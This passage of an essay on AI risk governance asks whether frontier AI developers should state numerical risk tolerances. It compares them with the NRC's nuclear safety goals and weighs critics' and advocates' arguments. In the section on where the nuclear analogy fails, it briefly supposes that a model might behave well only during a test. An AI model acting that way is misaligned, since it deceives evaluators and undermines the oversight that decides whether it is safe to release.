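The "added" chance of success also depends on the point of comparison. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If each new model adds 10 percent to the risk of the one before, no single release looks alarming, but after 24 releases the risk is about ten times higher. Comparing every model with the same fixed baseline would reveal the total increase, but such a baseline is becoming harder to find. As AI spreads into ordinary work, analysts will have fewer chances to observe what attackers can do without it.

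More detailed models would not necessarily be more accurate, because each extra step needs another estimate. Workshop participants worried that detail could give a false sense of accuracy when the evidence was poor. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several simpler models with different assumptions and seeing which results they share. Two models might give very different estimates of the yearly damage, but in both, stronger identity checks might reduce it more than better filters.

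Agreement between models can help a developer decide what to fix first, but it cannot show that the remaining risk is below 1 in 10,000, because all the models might share the same mistake. Flood forecasters can compare their predictions with past floods, but AI risk analysts have no record of the catastrophes they are trying to prevent and cannot wait for one before deciding which AI systems to release.

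## Does leaving out the number avoid false precision or hide accepted risk?

AI developers have some reason to describe risk in words rather than numbers, because they have no past catastrophes to check their estimates against. The NRC also had few accidents to learn from, but it set numerical targets in 1986.

| Case | Who chose the tolerance | Evidence for the estimate | Did a number bind decisions? | Main omissions |
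|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study (1975) | Nobody, though its summary implied that the risk was acceptable | Failure records for parts, expert judgment, two plants | No | Sabotage; differences between plants |
| NRC safety goals (1986) | The NRC's commissioners | PRAs of individual plants | Partly: they guide decisions on plant changes and limit the improvements the NRC demands | Sabotage; contaminated land |
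| Anthropic (2026) | Anthropic, weighing risks against benefits | Model tests, monitoring, judgment | No number to apply | Combined risk of successive models |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta (2026) | Each company | Capability tests, threat scenarios | No, but capability thresholds trigger safeguards | Acceptable probability of harm |
| xAI (2025) | xAI | Scores on two tests | Inconsistently, until xAI dropped the numbers | Number of attackers; likelihood of harm |

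The NRC's is the only case in which a public body chose a numerical tolerance. The commissioners stated how much risk they would accept even though they still considered PRA results too uncertain to serve as licensing standards and had disowned the summary of the 1975 study seven years earlier.

### The case against giving a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that a number can make a guess look like knowledge. In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic.

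One way to estimate the probability of a disaster is to count similar cases, as a car insurer does, but nothing in the past resembles human extinction caused by AI. Another way is to rely on a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often a much larger asteroid will hit. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. That leaves personal judgment, which the essay calls "feelings dressed up as numbers".

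These judgments vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median among forecasters with excellent records on other questions was 0.38 percent.

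A good forecasting record does not show whom to trust about rare events. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, showing that the other forecaster was better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts.

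Numbers are not always clear either. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that was about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

People can also choose their assumptions to get the number they want. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 estimates of the chance of various global disasters. Two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic used the same simple model but differed by a factor of more than 10 million. The lower one came from Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had done such research, and the higher one from two of its critics. The model clearly left plenty of room for their opinions, though this does not prove that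 anyone was dishonest.

A target can also cause trouble if people mistake it for an estimate. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA's managers told investigators that they had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) contrasts this with the estimate that NASA's engineers gave the physicist Richard Feynman, which was about 1 in 100 per launch. At the managers' figure, NASA could have expected to lose one shuttle in 270 years of daily launches, but it lost two in 135 flights.

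The 1975 comparison between reactors and lightning had a similar effect. Supporters of nuclear power cited it as settling the safety question, until Lewis's review found that the error bands were too narrow.

### The case for giving one

A developer that releases a model has decided that the remaining risk is low enough, even if nobody wrote down how low is enough. Stelling and colleagues point out that the developer's choice of safeguards implies a tolerance for risk, which outsiders can hardly examine if the developer never states it.

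Cohere's framework shows how a company can accept a risk by declining to estimate it. In the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Cohere left out nuclear and radiological weapons and models acting or copying themselves autonomously, explaining that studies of how likely these harms are had "limited" methodological maturity. That criticism is fair, but by leaving out the risks, Cohere treated an unknown probability much as if it were zero.

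Verbal ratings also often mix an estimate of a risk with a judgment about whether to accept it, according to Paté-Cornell (2025) in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*. A word such as "low" may mean that the harm is improbable, or only that the speaker is willing to accept it. An analyst should estimate the risk without considering what the decision-maker wants, and the decision-maker should then decide whether to accept it.

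Nobody can add up such ratings either. Suppose a company identifies 20 independent risks and rates each one low. The chance that at least one harm occurs in a year is about 0.2 percent if "low" means 1 in 10,000 per year, but 18 percent if it means 1 in 100.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that AI developers imply great confidence even when they avoid numbers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, published the essay, but the three were speaking for themselves. They reviewed five developers' frameworks from before April 2025 and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards.

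They object mainly to what the frameworks leave out. A company that guards only against the threats it lists is assuming that all the others together are small enough to ignore. Anthropic, for example, promised a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk. But the same policy left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a low estimate of the risk would justify leaving it out, but a lack of understanding does not.

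They would rather have a rough guess than "a shrug", because a 20 percent chance of disaster calls for a different response from a 0.2 percent chance. A developer could, for instance, estimate a 5 percent chance of catastrophe from causes nobody had anticipated. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably ask where the 5 percent came from, and the developer would have no good answer.

Both essays suit their authors' politics. Collman and colleagues think superintelligence would most likely end in disaster and expect honest numbers to show that companies should stop. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development, and high risk estimates help to justify those restrictions. But the points about implied confidence and missing evidence both hold whatever the true risk is.

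### Why false precision is a problem for estimates

The two essays are partly about different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor object to estimates, while Collman and colleagues want companies to publish both their estimates and their tolerances.

The couple planning an outdoor wedding could choose their 10 percent threshold without a forecast, and no evidence could prove it wrong. But if a surgeon who has done an operation four times tells a patient that the risk of dying is 3.27 percent, that is false precision, because the figure is a claim about the world that four operations cannot support.

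The NRC's commissioners could set their cancer objective without data on reactor accidents. They took the background cancer rate from death records and used their judgment to set the limit at 0.1 percent of it.

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore does not apply to a tolerance, because people can decide that a 1 in 100 chance of killing a million people is too high without a set of similar past events. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their argument to public policy, and write that forecasts "may be helpful to companies and other private decision makers". Their essay gives governments a reason not to enforce a tolerance with invented estimates, but it does not justify developers concealing how much risk they would accept.

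The separation is incomplete, because people usually want to know what meeting a tolerance would require before they choose it. The NRC's staff based their figure for large early releases partly on what existing plants could achieve. How much risk is worth accepting from AI also depends on its benefits, which are uncertain too. A company may not know what its tolerance should be, but if it keeps releasing models, it is already acting on one.

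### What use is a limit that nobody can check?

Koessler and colleagues favour numerical tolerances but concede that these are harder to apply than capability thresholds. If nobody can estimate the risk, every developer can claim to meet a numerical limit. Or the limit may create demand for estimates, which consultants will supply whether or not they have the evidence.

A proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, illustrates the difficulty. It would limit the existential risk from each leading company to a set level, for example 1 percent per month, with outside assessors judging whether the company complied. A company at that limit would still have an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. If five companies were at the limit and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe within a year would be 45 percent.

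Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates what it would take to keep to such a limit. In his scenario, without new safety research, the most advanced model's risk would be about 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. If the company used all its computing power for this, each halving would take about three months and the whole job about 17. If the research were half as productive as assumed, it would take 34 months, and the company could not meet both the limit and its 30-month deadline for finishing the model. But as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. An inspector could check whether a company had stopped training models much more easily than whether its monthly risk was below 1 percent.

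The nuclear record is a partial answer to this objection. Nobody can check the NRC's health objectives against death records, but the objectives became useful once engineers linked them to core damage frequency, which they could calculate from the failure rates of pumps and valves.

A tolerance can therefore be useful even if nobody can verify that a plant meets it, as long as people can connect it to something they can count. AI developers can count how often their filters fail, but they do not yet know how those failures affect the chance of a catastrophe.

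The history of nuclear power also gives reason to worry about invented estimates. General Electric put the chance of a failed shutdown at one in 400 trillion. Operating records eventually discredited that figure, but only because parts of shutdown systems fail often enough to study. An equally bad estimate of the chance that AI will cause a pandemic could go uncorrected until one happened.

Even very rough estimates can be enough to judge whether a risk is acceptable if they all fall on the same side of the limit. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the tournament's median estimates of extinction risk come to about 1 in 2,600 per year for the AI experts and 1 in 20,000 for the forecasters. Both are far above an annual limit of 1 in a million and well below a limit of 1 in 100, so a regulator with either limit would not need to know which group was right. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the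 decision would depend on which group was right. Without a stated limit, a regulator cannot tell whether the disagreement is worth resolving.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives much higher figures for a wider range of harms. Even assuming that companies and governments had adopted cost-effective safeguards, the experts gave five of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, a level that would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks. If the experts were ten times too pessimistic, a 10 percent risk would be 1 percent over five years, or about 1 in 500 per year. That is still 20 times a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the experts might share a bias much larger than a factor of ten. They could be right, but a company that calls the same risk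 "low" relies on judgment just as much.

Stelling and colleagues also argue that stating a tolerance makes any weakening visible. If a company raised its limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, everyone could see that it now accepted ten times as much risk, even if they distrusted its estimates. Anyone who compares xAI's frameworks can likewise see that it dropped two test limits in June 2026. It would be much harder to notice that a company promising "acceptable" risk had become more lenient.

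### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. These works often note that AI is software, changes much faster, is developed mainly by private companies and would be harder for inspectors to monitor. They also note that people disagree about the dangers of AI far more than they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

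Some of the differences make AI risk harder to estimate. The physics of a reactor is well understood, and the first nuclear risk analysts could use failure data from the Navy's submarine reactors, according to Paté-Cornell. AI models do not consist of parts that anyone can test separately, as Touzet and colleagues observe, so an analyst cannot calculate a model's failure rate from those of its parts.

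Adversaries also make AI risk hard to estimate. The NRC left sabotage out of its goals because it could not measure the risk, but deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers of AI. The model itself may also be an adversary, behaving well only during a test, which is not a concern with a reactor valve. These are good reasons to use wide error bands and distrust low estimates, but they do not affect how much risk people should be willing to accept.

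The lack of an independent regulator is a stronger objection to stating a number. The NRC does not own reactors or sell electricity, and it can refuse a licence. An AI developer chooses its own tolerance, estimates its own risk and profits from the release. It could pick a lenient limit, produce an estimate just below it and advertise the result. It can do the same with words, but a number would at least let outsiders compare its limit with those in other industries.

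A regulator can also consider the whole industry. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains that total risk may rise even if every company only matches the others, because more people use the models and someone may combine two of them to do more harm than they could with either alone.

The possible harm also differs in size. The AEC's worst unpublished estimate for a reactor accident was about 45,000 deaths, while some AI developers discuss human extinction. A limit on each person's risk does not capture this difference well. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), the engineer Chauncey Starr once proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year. If AI killed people separately at that rate, about 800,000 would die every year. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of AI killing everyone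 would give each person the same risk, but it could end in human extinction.

Existing rules for large accidents do not help much. Under the Dutch formula, an accident that killed 8 billion people could happen no more than once in

1,000 × (8,000,000,000)² = 6.4 × 10²² years

which is trillions of times the age of the universe. No analyst could show that an AI model met this limit, so in practice it would be a ban. Someone may want a ban, but should argue for it openly instead of deriving it from a formula for reactors.

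Narayanan and Kapoor warn that treating extinction as an infinite loss would make even a tiny probability of it outweigh every possible benefit, so governments would have to devote everything to preventing it. A limit on probability avoids this conclusion by letting a developer go ahead when the risk is below the limit, however bad the outcome would be. But this reasoning does not determine what the limit should be.

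Hatz argues that comparing two very different technologies can still provide useful warnings. An AI developer could repeat the mistakes of the 1975 summary, for example by leaving out delayed deaths or giving a figure with no range.

### Options between a single figure and a word

A developer that wants to keep using words like "low" could define them numerically. If "low" meant a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per year of causing at least 1,000 deaths, readers could compare one company's "low" with another's. Wisakanto and colleagues' likelihood bands work in much the same way. The bands are wide, but much narrower than the range of what "low" can mean now.

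A company could also publish a range with its reasons. Suppose it is 90 percent confident that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is between one in a million and 1 in 1,000, and its tolerance is 1 in 10,000. If the estimate is lognormal, there is a 29 percent chance that the true risk exceeds the tolerance. This range covers a factor of 1,000, so it avoids false precision. But the median would meet the tolerance and the mean would not, so the company would have to say in advance which it used.

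Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty, especially when people use it to compare very different risks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using subjective probabilities to express uncertainty when experts disagree about how likely a harm is. Beard and colleagues recommend structured methods such as Delphi, in which experts typically give estimates separately, see one another's reasons, then revise their answers. This process can reveal why they disagree, but it cannot replace missing evidence.

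If the details would help attackers or competitors, the company could show its numbers privately to auditors and regulators. Collman and colleagues would accept this if the officials had the skill to recognise bad estimates and the power to stop dangerous research. The public would then have to trust the officials, as it already has to trust METR's judgment of Anthropic's unpublished evidence.

Governments can also regulate things that are easier to observe. Gan considers rules that reserve a minimum share of a company's computing power for safety research. Inspectors would have to check that the research was about safety, but would not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The risk could still be high even if every company obeyed the rule, because nobody knows how well the research works.

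Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk from AI were negligible. One reader of their essay replied that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Ziosi and colleagues describe robust decision making, a method that could test for both. Climate planners use it to compare options across many possible futures. A government could ask how a delay or a stricter security rule would turn out if the yearly risk were 1 in a million, and if it were 1 in 100. The case for a policy that did reasonably well under both assumptions would not depend on a precise estimate of the risk. But if every option did badly under at least one of them, the government would still have to decide how much risk to take.

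### Who may accept risk for other people

Mountaineers can accept a 1 in 100 chance of dying on a climb because they are risking their own lives. An AI-assisted pandemic would kill many people who have never used AI and will get little of the profit. Khlaaf and Myers West explain that Starr thought an expert's job in a democracy ends with calculating the risk, and society then decides whether to accept it. Starr considered government by technical experts a sign of autocracy.

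Khlaaf and Myers West argue that because public bodies have not set a risk tolerance for AI, companies and AI safety organisations have taken over the decision. They accuse these groups of using a supposed arms race with China to justify accepting more risk, particularly in military uses. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* also objects to letting private companies alone decide what is "safe enough".

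Narayanan and Kapoor also appeal to democracy, but they use it to argue against restrictions. They think a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so people who want to restrict AI must justify their estimates. But a developer that releases a risky model also imposes risk on people who may reasonably reject its beliefs, so it is not obvious why only the government should have to justify itself.

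The NRC's procedure was far from perfect, but it was public. The agency asked for comments on a draft and printed two commissioners' additional views with the final policy. People who thought 0.1 percent was too high knew whom to complain to. A public body can still choose badly, especially if it also wants the technology to succeed, as the AEC did when it promoted nuclear power while regulating it. A government that sees AI as a race might set a very lenient limit, but it would at least have to defend that limit to voters.

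Those voters would be only some of the people at risk. The NRC could reasonably set goals for Americans living near American reactors. Several of the leading AI developers are also based in the United States, but about 96 percent of the world's population lives elsewhere. No existing institution can accept a global risk on everyone's behalf. An international agreement on a limit would come closer to doing so, but the countries that promised in Seoul to develop shared thresholds did not produce any at the next summit.

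Until regulators set a risk tolerance through a democratically legitimate process, Campos and colleagues want each developer to justify any large departure from the risk other industries accept, for example with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. When Stelling and colleagues examined the twelve frameworks in 2025, no developer had documented how it chose its tolerance, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input.
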